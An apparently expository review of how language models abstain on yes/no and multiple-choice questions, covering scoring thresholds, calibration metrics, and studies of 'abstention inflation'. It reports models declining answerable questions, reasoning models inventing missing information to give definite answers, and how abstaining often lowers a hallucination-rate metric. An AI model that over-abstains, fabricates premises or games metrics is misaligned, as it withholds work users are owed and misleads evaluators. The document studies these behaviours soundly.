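The +1/−1/0 rule sets $t$ at 0.5, so a model never gains by replying "Unknown" to an answerable yes/no question. Its confidence in the likelier answer is at least 0.5, and at exactly 0.5 guessing and abstaining both score 0 on average. The rule does discourage blind guessing on a four-option question, where a guess scores 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 on average. It therefore loses most of its effect when an evaluator copies it from a short-answer or multiple-choice test to a yes/no test.

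| Scoring rule | Correct | "Unknown" | Wrong | $t$ | Can "Unknown" pay on an answerable yes/no question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| +1/−1/0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | No |
| I-CALM's payoffs | 1 | 0.4 | −1 | 0.7 | Yes, below 0.7 |
| Penalty of 3 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 0.75 | Yes, below 0.75 |
| Payment of 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | Yes, below 0.75 |

A miscalibrated model might be right less than half the time at some confidence level, but under the +1/−1/0 rule, swapping its "yes" and "no" answers at that level would score higher than abstaining.

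Abstaining is also less efficient on yes/no questions than on questions with more options. A calibrated model's preferred answer has at least a 50% chance of being right, so on average the model gives up at least one correct answer for each error it avoids by abstaining. On four-option questions, that chance can be as low as 25%, so abstaining can avoid three errors for each correct answer lost.

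### The 100-question example with "Unknown" answers

In the 100-question example, suppose a later step replaces the 30 answers at confidence 0.60 with "Unknown". The table compares this policy with answering every question and with keeping only the 40 answers at confidence 0.95. ECE, the Brier score and AUROC cover only the answered questions.

| Measure | All answered | 30 "Unknown" | 60 "Unknown" |
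|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, "Unknown" counted as wrong | 73% | 57% | 36% |
| Accuracy, "Unknown" left out | 73% | 81.4% | 90% |
| ECE | 0.070 | 0.071 | 0.050 |
| Brier score | 0.179 | 0.147 | 0.093 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Total score, +1/−1/0 | 46 | 44 | 32 |
| Total score, $t = 0.75$ | −8 | 18 | 24 |

Counting the 30 "Unknown" answers as errors lowers accuracy by 16 points, while excluding them raises it by more than 8. Neither figure shows whether abstaining was worthwhile, because the first penalizes an "Unknown" as much as a wrong answer and the second ignores the 16 correct answers that abstaining discarded.

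The Brier score appears to improve from 0.179 to 0.147, although no confidence changed. The remaining answers are more accurate, which lowers the base-rate term from 0.197 to 0.151. The calibration term rises slightly, from 0.0053 to 0.0057, and resolution falls from 0.023 to 0.010. A model that abstains can therefore get a better Brier score than one that answers everything, even if its confidence is no more informative. To compare the two fairly, an evaluator can use only the questions that both answered, or get a forced answer and its confidence for every question.

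Another option is to treat "Unknown" as a P(yes) of 0.5, which adds 0.25 to the sum of squared errors for each abstention. The example's Brier score would then be 0.178, almost the same as before. This makes sense because the 30 discarded answers were only 53% accurate. This option wouldn't suit a test where most labels are "yes", since a model with no other information should give a P(yes) above 0.5.

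ECE can't replace a score for abstention either. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong has no calibration error if its confidence is always 0%. A coherent model can't do this on yes/no questions, because it would pick the other answer. But the earlier model that always reports 0.5 on a balanced test also has an ECE of 0, even though half its answers are wrong.

### What overconfidence costs

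The last two rows of the table lead to different decisions about the 30 answers at 0.60. Under the +1/−1/0 rule, they are worth 16 − 14 = 2 points, so removing them lowers the score from 46 to 44. At $t = 0.75$, they are worth 16 − 42 = −26 points, so removing them raises the score from −8 to 18.

Answering only the top group would raise the score to 24. The model misses those 6 points because it is overconfident about the middle group. Its confidence there is 0.80, which is above the threshold, but only 70% of the answers are correct, so they earn 21 points and lose 27. Temperature scaling would lower the middle group's confidence to 0.73, below the threshold, and leave the top group above it at 0.89. The score would then rise to 24 through better decisions about when to answer, with no added knowledge about the questions.

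A single threshold can also fail when a model is biased towards one answer. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) found that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. The earlier model gave 50 "yes" and 50 "no" answers, all at confidence 0.7, and got 30 of the "yes" answers and 40 of the "no" answers right. At $t = 0.75$, answering everything scores 70 − 90 = −20. Under Chow's rule, applied to the reported confidence, the model abstains on all 100 questions and scores 0. With a lower threshold for "no", the model could give only its "no" answers and score 40 − 30 = 10. Recalibrating P(yes) would allow the same decision with a single threshold.

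### Coverage and risk

When evaluators disagree about how heavily to penalize an error, they can report how accuracy changes with the number of questions answered. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers with yes or no, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong, or 1 minus selective accuracy.

A risk-coverage curve shows the two together. The evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident, then calculates the error rate for each possible cut-off. The example has three distinct confidence levels and so three real cut-offs:

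| Lowest confidence answered | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40% | 10.0% |
| 0.80 | 70% | 18.6% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 27.0% |

A user who needs at least 80% accuracy could accept 70% of the answers, and one who needs 90% could accept 40%. The area under the curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. In this example, the area is about 0.155 if tied answers are ordered randomly. It would be 0.27 if confidence were unrelated to correctness, because the error rate would be the same at every cut-off. If every correct answer ranked above every wrong one, it would be about 0.04.

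The area depends on accuracy as well as ranking, so a model with fewer errors can have the lower area even if its confidence is less informative. Like AUROC, the area doesn't change if the confidence values change but their order stays the same. The inflated version of the example, with confidences of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, has the same curve, but at $t = 0.75$ it would answer all 100 questions and score −8. A good curve therefore shows that a useful confidence threshold exists, but that threshold may differ from $t$.

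Terven and colleagues connect the curve to Chow's rule. In their version of the payoffs, the average score per question is

$$\text{coverage} \times (\text{selective accuracy} - t)$$

The score is positive only if selective accuracy exceeds $t$. Always abstaining scores 0, so any system with a negative score would do better by never answering. All four models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9 when they answered without the consistency check, even though the prompt stated the payoffs.

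### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A threshold chosen from a sample may do worse on new questions. In the example, 10% of the answers at 0.95 were wrong, but with only 40 answers the true error rate could easily be 15%.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, allow for this by using a cautious estimate of the error rate. The analyst first lists $K$ candidate thresholds, a highest acceptable error rate, and a permitted chance $\delta$ that the guarantee fails. For each threshold, the analyst takes the $n$ calibration questions the model would answer, finds the share $\hat{R}$ that it gets wrong, and calculates an upper bound:

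$$\hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The analyst then picks the threshold that lets the model answer the most questions while keeping this bound within the acceptable rate. Dividing $\delta$ among the $K$ candidates corrects for the greater chance of a lucky result when trying several thresholds.

These are the bounds for the example with three candidates and $\delta = 0.05$. The last column shows what they would be with ten times as many questions and the same error rates.

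| Lowest confidence answered | Observed error rate | Bound, 100 questions | Bound, 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| 0.80 | 19% | 36% | 24% |
| 0.60 | 27% | 41% | 32% |

If the acceptable error rate is 20%, no threshold qualifies with 100 questions, and the method reports the target as unattainable. With 1,000 questions, the threshold of 0.95 qualifies. Dong and Shinnou also offer a tighter, exact binomial bound. With 100 questions, it gives about 25% instead of 33% for the top group, which is still above the 20% limit.

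The method needs only a confidence and a right-or-wrong mark for each question, so the theorem applies to yes/no questions as well as the multiple-choice and open-ended ones in the experiments. The guarantee doesn't require calibrated confidence, but confidence that ranks answers badly will lead to many abstentions. However, Dong and Shinnou's pseudocode tries every confidence value in the data as a threshold and doesn't divide $\delta$ by the number of thresholds tried. Their theorem doesn't cover that procedure, so users should fix the candidate thresholds in advance and divide $\delta$ by their number.

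Conformal abstention usually limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model declines, rather than as a share of the answers given. A standard version counts the wrong answers $W$ that a threshold would let through among $N$ calibration questions, and picks the lowest threshold for which $(W+1)/(N+1)$ is within the limit. In the example, answering the top two groups gives 14/101 = 13.9%, which meets a limit of 15%, but 18.6% of the answers a user would see are wrong. A system that answered ten questions in 100 and got all ten wrong would also meet the limit. Terven and colleagues warn against confusing the two rates.

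Both guarantees assume that the calibration questions and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning they could swap places without changing the statistics. Dong and Shinnou's proof makes the stronger assumption that they are independent draws from the same source. The model and its settings must also stay the same. The guarantees wouldn't hold separately for "yes" and "no" answers unless the analyst calibrated each group, and a guarantee calibrated on BoolQ wouldn't cover legal questions. Terven and colleagues trained a program to decide which short answers to release and calibrated it on one trivia dataset, but it scored worse on a second dataset than always abstaining would have.

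### When "Unknown" is the correct label

Under Chow's payoffs, "Unknown" counts as declining to answer. But when a question's gold label is Unknown, "Unknown" is the correct answer and should earn full credit. Wen and colleagues list PubMedQA as another dataset with such a label. The answers to its biomedical questions are "yes", "no" and "maybe", where "maybe" means the evidence given is highly uncertain.

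A third label changes when "Unknown" pays. Let $y$ be the probability that "yes" is correct and $u$ the probability that the gold label is Unknown. Suppose every correct label earns 1, a wrong "yes" or "no" loses $t/(1-t)$, and a false abstention earns 0. Then "yes" beats "Unknown" when

$$y > t + (1-t)u$$

Suppose the probability that a question has no yes/no answer is $u = 0.2$. Under +1/−1/0 scoring, "yes" then has a higher expected score than "Unknown" only if the probability $y$ that "yes" is correct is above 0.6. If $y$ is 0.55, "yes" earns 0.10 on average and "Unknown" earns 0.20. The rule can therefore give a model a reason to reply "Unknown" when some questions have no yes/no answer, but not when all of them have one.

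Overall accuracy still doesn't show which labels a model gets wrong, so Unknown needs its own precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's "Unknown" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of gold Unknown questions on which it answers "Unknown". In Huang and colleagues' FOLIO results, 61 of GPT-5.2's 117 "Unknown" answers were correct, a precision of 52%. The model answered "Unknown" on 61 of the 69 gold Unknown questions, a recall of 88%. A model that always answered "Unknown" would have a recall of 100% but a precision of only 34%.

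Some papers calculate recall differently. The formula in Wen and colleagues' survey also counts wrong answers to answerable questions as missed abstentions. GPT-5.2 gave ten such answers, which lowers its recall to 61/79 = 77%. That definition makes sense if abstaining is meant to avoid errors, but it no longer measures whether the model can recognise a question that the premises leave open.

The survey also includes effective reliability, which is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of questions. This is the +1/−1/0 score averaged over all questions. GPT-5.2 scores (69 − 18)/204 = 25%, with no credit for its 61 correct "Unknown" answers. When the gold answer is "Unknown", a model loses a point for answering yes or no but gains nothing for answering "Unknown".

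### The "hallucination rate"

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes one of the best-known measures of abstention. The hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{abstentions}}$$

In the 100-question example, the rate is 27/27 = 100% when the model answers everything, even though only 27 of its 100 answers are wrong. Any model that made at least one error and never abstained would have the same rate. Replacing the 30 least confident answers with "Unknown" lowers it to 13/43 = 30%. Replacing only the 16 correct answers in that group would also lower it, to 27/43 = 63%, although the model would still make all 27 errors.

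A model can therefore get a low hallucination rate by abstaining often. In early December 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rates, at 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, came next at 8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is correct answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions, so the model answered about 12% of questions wrong, and its hallucination rate was roughly 12/21 = 57%. Artificial Analysis thus ranks it first on net score but far from first on hallucination rate. The net score better reflects the value of the answers, provided that a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good.

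*AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests whether models can recall facts without tools or supporting text, and doesn't use yes/no questions. Its hallucination rates wouldn't carry over to yes/no questions, because about half of guesses there are right. Suppose a model doesn't know the answers to 40 questions, guesses on 20 and abstains on the other 20. If every guess is wrong, as is likely with obscure names or dates, its hallucination rate is 20/(20 + 20) = 50%. On yes/no questions, about 10 of the guesses would be right, and the same behaviour would give a rate of 10/(10 + 20) = 33%.

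## Does offering "Unknown" reveal uncertainty or create it?

Adding "Unknown" to the options can make a model abstain on questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. Ling and colleagues call this "abstention inflation" and argue that it is often caused by the prompt rather than by the model's uncertainty. Their experiments show a large effect on logic questions, but there is much weaker evidence that the models could reliably answer the questions they abstained on.

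### The effect on accuracy

Ling and colleagues gave three models 500 FLD items and 500 FOLIO items, each set split evenly between True and False. The models reasoned in writing before answering. One prompt offered only True and False, and the other added "Unknown" ("Uncertain" for FOLIO). The figures are percentages of all items.

| Model and items | Accuracy without "Unknown" | Accuracy with it | "Unknown" answers | Wrong without it | Wrong with it |
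|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9 | 23.2 | 69.4 | 38.1 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 | 21.6 | 4.6 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5 | 54.1 | 38.6 | 23.5 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2 | 72.0 | 22.2 | 15.8 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0 | 75.4 | 19.4 | 13.0 | 5.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0 | 79.2 | 15.4 | 12.0 | 5.4 |
| Average | 79.3 | 59.5 | 34.5 | 20.7 | 6.0 |

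Offering "Unknown" lowered accuracy by 19.8 points on average, and every "Unknown" was a false abstention. On four sets of four-option questions, it lowered average accuracy by only 1.2 points, and no model chose it on more than 7.4% of any set. These figures may not apply to the public versions of the models, because a partner company hosted the tested models on its own hardware, and Ling and colleagues warn that this made their performance very different.

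Wrong answers also became much rarer, and accuracy on the answered items rose from 79% to 91%. Whether the option did harm therefore depends on $t$, the probability of being correct above which answering scores better than abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 1 and "Unknown" scores 0, the average score per 100 items falls from 59 to 54. At $t = 0.75$, where an error loses 3 points, it rises from 17 to 42. The option starts to raise the score at a $t$ of about 0.57.

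### Changing the word but not the instructions

Renaming the option made little difference to how often models abstained. "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" produced about as many abstentions as "Unknown", and labelling the three options A, B and C changed the rate by at most 6.3 points. When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the rate stayed within 6.2 points of its earlier level. One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The researchers conclude that having an extra option triggers abstention, whatever its name.

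But the instructions had changed too. In the two-option FLD prompt, the task was to say whether a hypothesis was "logically true or false". The three-option prompt changed this to "logically true, false, or undetermined", and the random-word prompts kept that wording. A model given the options True, False and Cerulean can therefore match Cerulean to "undetermined". A cleaner test would keep "true or false" in the instructions and add only the random word to the options.

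The comparison with four-option questions has the same weakness, because the only change there was the addition of a fifth option, "Unknown", while the instructions stayed the same. "Unknown" also means something different in the two settings. In FLD and FOLIO, it is one of three standard verdicts on a conclusion, whereas a medical exam question normally has its correct answer among the original four options.

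Ling and colleagues reply that a signal that varies this much with format can't be a stable measure of uncertainty. Their results on LogiQA, a set of four-option reasoning questions, support this by showing that a model can rarely abstain even when it doesn't know many of the answers. GPT-5.4-nano got only 50.6% of the questions right without the "Unknown" option, yet chose "Unknown" on just 5.6% of them when it could.

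### How many known answers did "Unknown" hide?

To find out what the models could have answered, Ling and colleagues returned to the items on which they had abstained and demanded True or False. The forced answers were about 66% correct. (An earlier version of the study tried to convert "Unknown" answers into definite ones.)

Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $\alpha$ of these items and flips a coin on the rest. Its forced accuracy is then

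$$P = \alpha + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \alpha = 2P - 1$$

With $P = 0.66$, this gives $\alpha = 0.32$, so the model knew the answer in about a third of its abstentions. Ling and colleagues call this figure a strict lower bound, but that holds only if the model has no partial knowledge. A model that is 66% sure of every item would also get 66% right, without knowing any of the answers for certain. If $t$ were 0.75, it should abstain on all of them. Misconceptions would bias the estimate downward, because a model does worse than chance on the questions they affect.

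They also argue that forced accuracy would have been near 50% if the items had just been hard. That is true of items on which a model can only guess, but on most hard questions it has some evidence for one answer.

GPT-5.4-nano's result on FLD is the weakest evidence for hidden knowledge in the table, although Ling and colleagues present it as the clearest single case against genuine uncertainty. The model abstained on 69.4% of items, more than the 61.9% it had answered correctly without the "Unknown" option. But its forced accuracy on the abstained items was 52.5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing and gives a known share of only 5%.

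The same formula applies to the original two-option accuracy. For GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, 2 × 0.619 − 1 = 0.24, so the model answered about 24% of the questions correctly without guessing and guessed on the other 76%. If it replaced every guess with "Unknown", its accuracy would fall to 24%, and the measured figure was 23.2%. The prediction is within 4 points of the measured accuracy in all six rows of the table, and averages 59% against a measured 59.5%. The drop in accuracy is therefore about what it would be if the models had just stopped guessing. They can't have done exactly that, since they still gave some wrong answers and did better than chance when forced to answer.

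The 66% may also overstate what the models could do at the time. The follow-up prompt told them to pay more attention and said that the question "can be reasoned out", which gave them a second attempt and ruled out "Unknown" as the correct answer. The original results suggest a lower figure. Accuracy fell by 19.8 points while abstention rose by 34.5, so if accuracy on the other items didn't change, the models had originally answered 19.8/34.5 = 57% of the items they later abstained on correctly. The known share would then be about 15%.

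### Two labels or three

Adding "Unknown" to a logic question also changes the problem the model must solve. Suppose its probabilities for an item are 0.33 for True, 0.17 for False and 0.50 for Unknown. With three labels, "Unknown" is the best answer even under plain accuracy scoring. With only True and False, the probability of True becomes 0.33/0.50 = 0.66. A model with the same beliefs would therefore answer "Unknown" to the three-label prompt and get 66% of its forced answers right on the two-label prompt.

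The models could reasonably treat "Unknown" as a possible answer, since they weren't told that every item had a definite one. The models gave it on 85.1% of the items whose gold label was "Unknown", and Ling and colleagues grant that this shows some ability to discriminate. They say they want to preserve this behaviour and object only to abstention that doesn't separate unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

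They also asked the models whether they had abstained because the question was too difficult or because the information given was insufficient. Depending on the model and dataset, the models chose insufficient information 94.6% to 100% of the time. Ling and colleagues see this as a failure of introspection, because the models could answer many of these items when forced. But "Unknown" means insufficient information in this task, so a model that had missed a proof would give the same reason. The result therefore suggests that the abstentions reflect mistaken logic more than doubt.

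One of their examples shows how such a mistake can look like hidden knowledge. In a FOLIO item, Jack is an employee or a wage earner, all employees are wage earners, all wage earners are human, and Jack is either a human or a phone. Jack must therefore be human and not a phone, so "Jack is a thing and an iPhone" is False. GPT-5.4-nano answered False when it had two options. With three, it reasoned that nothing in the premises forces Jack to be an iPhone and answered "Uncertain".

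Ling and colleagues count this as reasoning that reached the correct label before the final answer overrode it. However, the model had shown only that the premises don't prove the claim, not that they rule it out, so "Uncertain" was the right label for its reasoning. A model that must choose between True and False can treat "not proved" as False and be right by luck. This could also inflate the forced accuracy. If two-thirds of the abstained items were labeled False, a model could get 67% of them right by always answering False.

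Another example fits their theory better. In one FLD item, the question is whether Kendra is presidential, which follows from a chain of five facts. GPT-5.4-nano found the chain when it had two options, but with "Unknown" available, it stopped searching after finding no single fact that stated what it needed. The option did create this abstention, apparently by making it acceptable to stop searching early. The reasoning never reached the correct answer, so the final step could not have overridden it.

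### Looking for the answer inside the model

Ling and colleagues claim more generally that the written reasoning and the middle layers of the network preserve the correct answer, and that later layers replace it with "Unknown". To test the claim about reasoning, they took a smaller language model trained to judge whether one text supports or contradicts another, and used it to classify each reasoning trace as supporting True, False or neither. It failed to find the correct label in 34.4% of traces without the "Unknown" option and 37.0% with it, a much smaller change than the drop in accuracy.

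That comparison covers all the answerable items, including those on which the models didn't abstain. On the abstained items, 40.6% of traces pointed to the correct label, 37.4% to the opposite label, and the rest to neither. Among the traces that favoured True or False, 52.0% favoured the correct one, which is not significantly better than chance ($p = 0.26$). The 40.6% therefore can't confirm the estimate that the models knew the answer in about a third of abstentions. Ling and colleagues acknowledge this and base their argument on the forced answers.

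The layer-by-layer analysis used a "logit lens", which converts the activity at each layer into word probabilities as if it were the last layer. It covered three versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, just before each gave a one-word answer without written reasoning. When the prompt offered "UNKNOWN", the log-probability of that word rose mainly in the last eight of 33 layers. At the final layer, the rise was 11.7 for the version with supervised fine-tuning, 5.4 for the base model and 0.6 for a version trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

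A rise is unsurprising, because the new prompt named the word and explained when to use it. The test also didn't measure whether the middle layers favoured the correct choice between True and False, so the claim that they preserve it is an inference, as Ling and colleagues concede. On abstained items that the model could supposedly solve, the score for "UNKNOWN" was within about one log unit of its score on items the model had got wrong without the option. This similarity is consistent with ordinary uncertainty.

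### Difficulty, training and size

The models tended to abstain on the same items each time. When Ling and colleagues repeated the three-option prompt three more times, the models abstained every time on 66.1% of the items they had originally abstained on. The figure would have been about 8% if each repeat had been an independent draw at the abstention rate for that model and dataset. Raising the sampling temperature changed the abstention rate by at most 7.4 points, and moving "Unknown" to another place in the list changed it by at most 4.1. These results rule out noise as the explanation, but difficulty could still explain the abstentions, because a model that finds an item hard would tend to find it hard on every attempt.

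Models abstained more often on FLD as the proofs grew longer, with a rank correlation of 0.32. This pattern is consistent with genuine uncertainty. But abstention rates could exceed 20% even on items that needed only one to three steps, so difficulty doesn't fully explain them.

Instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow instructions, raised both accuracy and false abstention in the two smallest Gemma 4 models. On FLD, each point of accuracy gained came with 0.8 to 1.5 points of extra false abstention. In the 26B and 31B versions, the tuned and base models abstained at nearly the same rate. Ling and colleagues suggest that training rewards abstaining on questions that are too hard for the model as much as abstaining on unanswerable ones. This would explain why the smaller models overuse "Unknown", but the researchers didn't vary the training data to test it.

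### Does abstention follow confidence?

A better test of whether abstention reflects doubt is to measure the model's confidence before offering it the option to abstain. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, did this with 1,000 four-option questions. GPT-4o first answered all the questions and got 63.7% right. It then received the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that some might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Every question did have a correct answer. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong.

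GPT-4o's confidence in the first run predicted its abstentions in the second far better than a separate measure of question difficulty did. A 10-point increase in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and the model was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Know When Not to Answer in Medical QA?*, also report a positive link between uncertainty and abstention in preliminary tests.

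Kumaran and colleagues then changed Gemma 3 27B's confidence directly, by adding a pattern to its internal activity. Abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. They derived the pattern by comparing the model's activity on two sets of questions: those where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, and those where it didn't. The pattern may therefore have encoded a tendency to answer as well as confidence in the answer, in which case part of the effect would be unsurprising.

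Abstention followed confidence only loosely. GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was 69.1%, just 5 points above its original accuracy. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90, so answering only the 43% of questions it was most confident about could have given an accuracy above 90%. Abstentions were informative about uncertainty, but the confidence score from the first run was much more so. The link between confidence and abstention should carry over to yes/no questions, but the 77% threshold probably depends on the prompt and the number of options. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of the questions when allowed to.

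Adding an option can also change a model's answer even when the model doesn't choose that option. *Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on the same four-option questions with and without "I don't know". When it was offered, the models rarely chose it but often switched to a different answer. On one set of 100 questions, a Qwen model changed 2 of its wrong answers to "I don't know" and 21 to another option.

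Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal treat any such switch as an abstention. This cut wrong answers from 40% of questions to 20%, but it also discarded correct answers to about 9% of questions. The switches were therefore a useful sign of uncertainty, although some may have come from the new order of the options, since "I don't know" appeared at a random place in the list. Like Kalai and colleagues' consistency check, the method would probably work less well on yes/no questions, where two guesses often agree.

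### Answering when no answer is warranted

Models also make the opposite mistake and answer when they should abstain. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with a false premise, no known answer or missing information. To make mathematics problems unanswerable, for example, they deleted everything before the final question. They counted a reply as an abstention if it declined to answer, expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem. A small language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

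Depending on the dataset, models abstained on anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the unanswerable questions. Larger Llama models did hardly better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Their reasoning often contained expressions of doubt, but they still gave a definite answer, sometimes after making up the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can internally detect that a problem is unsolvable and still fail to abstain.

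These results don't contradict those of Ling and colleagues, who suggest that training can produce too little abstention on unanswerable questions and too much on answerable ones. The prompts also differ. The FLD and FOLIO test listed "Unknown" as a possible answer, while a model given a truncated mathematics problem has to detect on its own that something is missing.

Training also had roughly similar effects in both studies. Kirichenko and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning and training on preferred answers usually increased abstention, although fine-tuning reduced it on questions with missing context. Reinforcement learning for correct answers then lowered abstention; a reward for correct answers alone gives no credit for abstaining. In the Olmo test, the fine-tuned version showed the largest rise for "UNKNOWN" and the reinforcement-learning version the smallest.

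*Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan et al., 2024) used 2,900 questions with five options, one of which was "I Don't Know/None of the above". The researchers made half of the questions unanswerable by replacing the correct option with a plausible wrong one. This design can't be used for yes/no questions, because removing the correct answer would leave only one option. The combined label also covers both doubt and a definite judgement that every other option is wrong.

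Wen, Howe and Wang (2024) included yes/no questions from PubMedQA in *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations*. They treated questions labeled "maybe" as ones whose correct answer is Unknown, and asked models to reply "Unanswerable" when unsure. The table gives abstention rates on both answerable and unanswerable questions. For the five-option tests, the rate on answerable questions can be calculated from the overall rate, since half of the questions were unanswerable.

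| Test | Model | Abstained, unanswerable | Abstained, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, five options | GPT-4 Turbo | 26.0% | 2.4% |
| Exam questions, five options | Mistral 7B | 18.6% | 9.2% |
| Exam questions, with a warning about errors | Mistral 7B | 71.4% | 57.0% |
| Simple facts, five options | GPT-4 Turbo | 83.6% | 8.2% |
| PubMedQA, yes/no | GPT-4o | 38.2% | 30.1% |
| FLD and FOLIO, true/false | Average of three models | 85.1% | 34.5% |

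A high abstention rate on unanswerable questions can come from good judgement or from a general readiness to abstain. With the warning, Mistral 7B abstained much more often on unanswerable exam questions, but it also abstained on most of the answerable ones. GPT-4o hardly distinguished answerable from unanswerable PubMedQA questions, even when given the relevant passage. The PubMedQA comparison is less clear-cut than the others because its "maybe" label means that the evidence is uncertain, and only about a tenth of the questions have that label.

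When Wen, Howe and Wang removed the passages that the questions depended on, all six models they tested tended not to abstain on yes/no questions, and two almost never did. Much of this tendency, which looks like the reverse of abstention inflation, came from the wording of the prompt. For BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes/no questions, the prompt told models to answer only "yes" or "no" but also to answer "Unanswerable" when unsure. Removing the first instruction raised abstention by Flan-T5, a small Google model, from 0% to 80%. On yes/no questions about research papers, however, removing it lowered GPT-3.5's abstention from 98% to 43%.

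Ling and colleagues saw almost no effect when they changed the word for abstaining, but their result doesn't hold for every model and task. Replacing "Unanswerable" with "Maybe" cut abstention by Vicuna, another small model, from 90% to 9% on PubMedQA. However, "Maybe" is a weaker claim than "Unanswerable", so a model could reasonably use the two differently.

Removing a passage doesn't always make a question unanswerable. In a sample of BioASQ questions that GPT-3.5 answered without the passage, about 90% of its answers were correct, presumably from memory. Most of the wrong answers seemed to reflect a habit of saying "yes". When Wen, Howe and Wang replaced a key word with its opposite, such as "decreased" with "increased", GPT-3.5 still answered "yes".

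## Can models be told or trained to abstain at the right point?

A prompt can state the confidence threshold $t$ above which answering scores better than abstaining. Training can reward the model for abstaining below $t$, or for stating its confidence accurately. Small open models mostly ignore a stated threshold, some larger ones follow it loosely, and training has had mixed results. The experiments used short-answer, multiple-choice and mathematics questions, so their figures don't apply directly to yes/no questions.

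### Stating the threshold in the prompt

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon tested four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters), each at three stages of post-training, on trivia questions with short answers. Moon used Kalai and colleagues' wording, "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%", and told the models that an abstention would score as 75% correct. In some prompts, Moon also told them to reply with only the answer or "I abstain". The table shows the percentage of 500 questions on which the models abstained.

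| Models and prompt | No rule | $t$ = 0.5 | $t$ = 0.75 | $t$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 small models, without the line | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| 12 small models, with the line | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| Qwen3 14B, with the line | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, with the line | 57 | 79 | 80 | 80 |

At $t = 0.75$, the extra line raised the small models' abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 should increase abstention, but abstention fell by only 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. When the models were allowed to say "I don't know" but given no threshold, they abstained 55% of the time. An evaluator who saw only the 91% figure could easily conclude that the models were following the rule.

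A model could follow the thresholds and still abstain at the same rate at all three, because it should always abstain if it gives every answer less than a 50% chance of being right. These models got only 35% to 61% of the questions right when they had to answer. But their abstentions didn't reflect all the information they had about which answers were right. After recalibration, their P(True) was above 0.5 on 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were correct.

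Yes/no questions would give a clearer test, because a coherent model should not abstain at $t = 0.4$ if every question has a yes or no answer. Any abstention would come from the wording or from incoherent confidence. The effect of the extra line probably carries over, since Ling and colleagues saw abstention rise on true/false items when they offered "Unknown".

### Two tests of whether decisions follow the threshold

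Moon's first test doesn't require an estimate of the model's confidence. If a model declines a question at $t = 0.5$ but answers it at $t = 0.9$, no fixed probability can justify both decisions, because that probability would have to be both below 0.5 and above 0.9. Moon checked for such reversals across five thresholds, using the prompts without the extra line. They occurred on 1.4% to 40.1% of the questions, depending on the model version, with an average of 13.5%. Some of the reversals may be noise, and stating a threshold could itself change how confident a model is. With the extra line, reversals were much rarer, but only because the models abstained on nearly every question.

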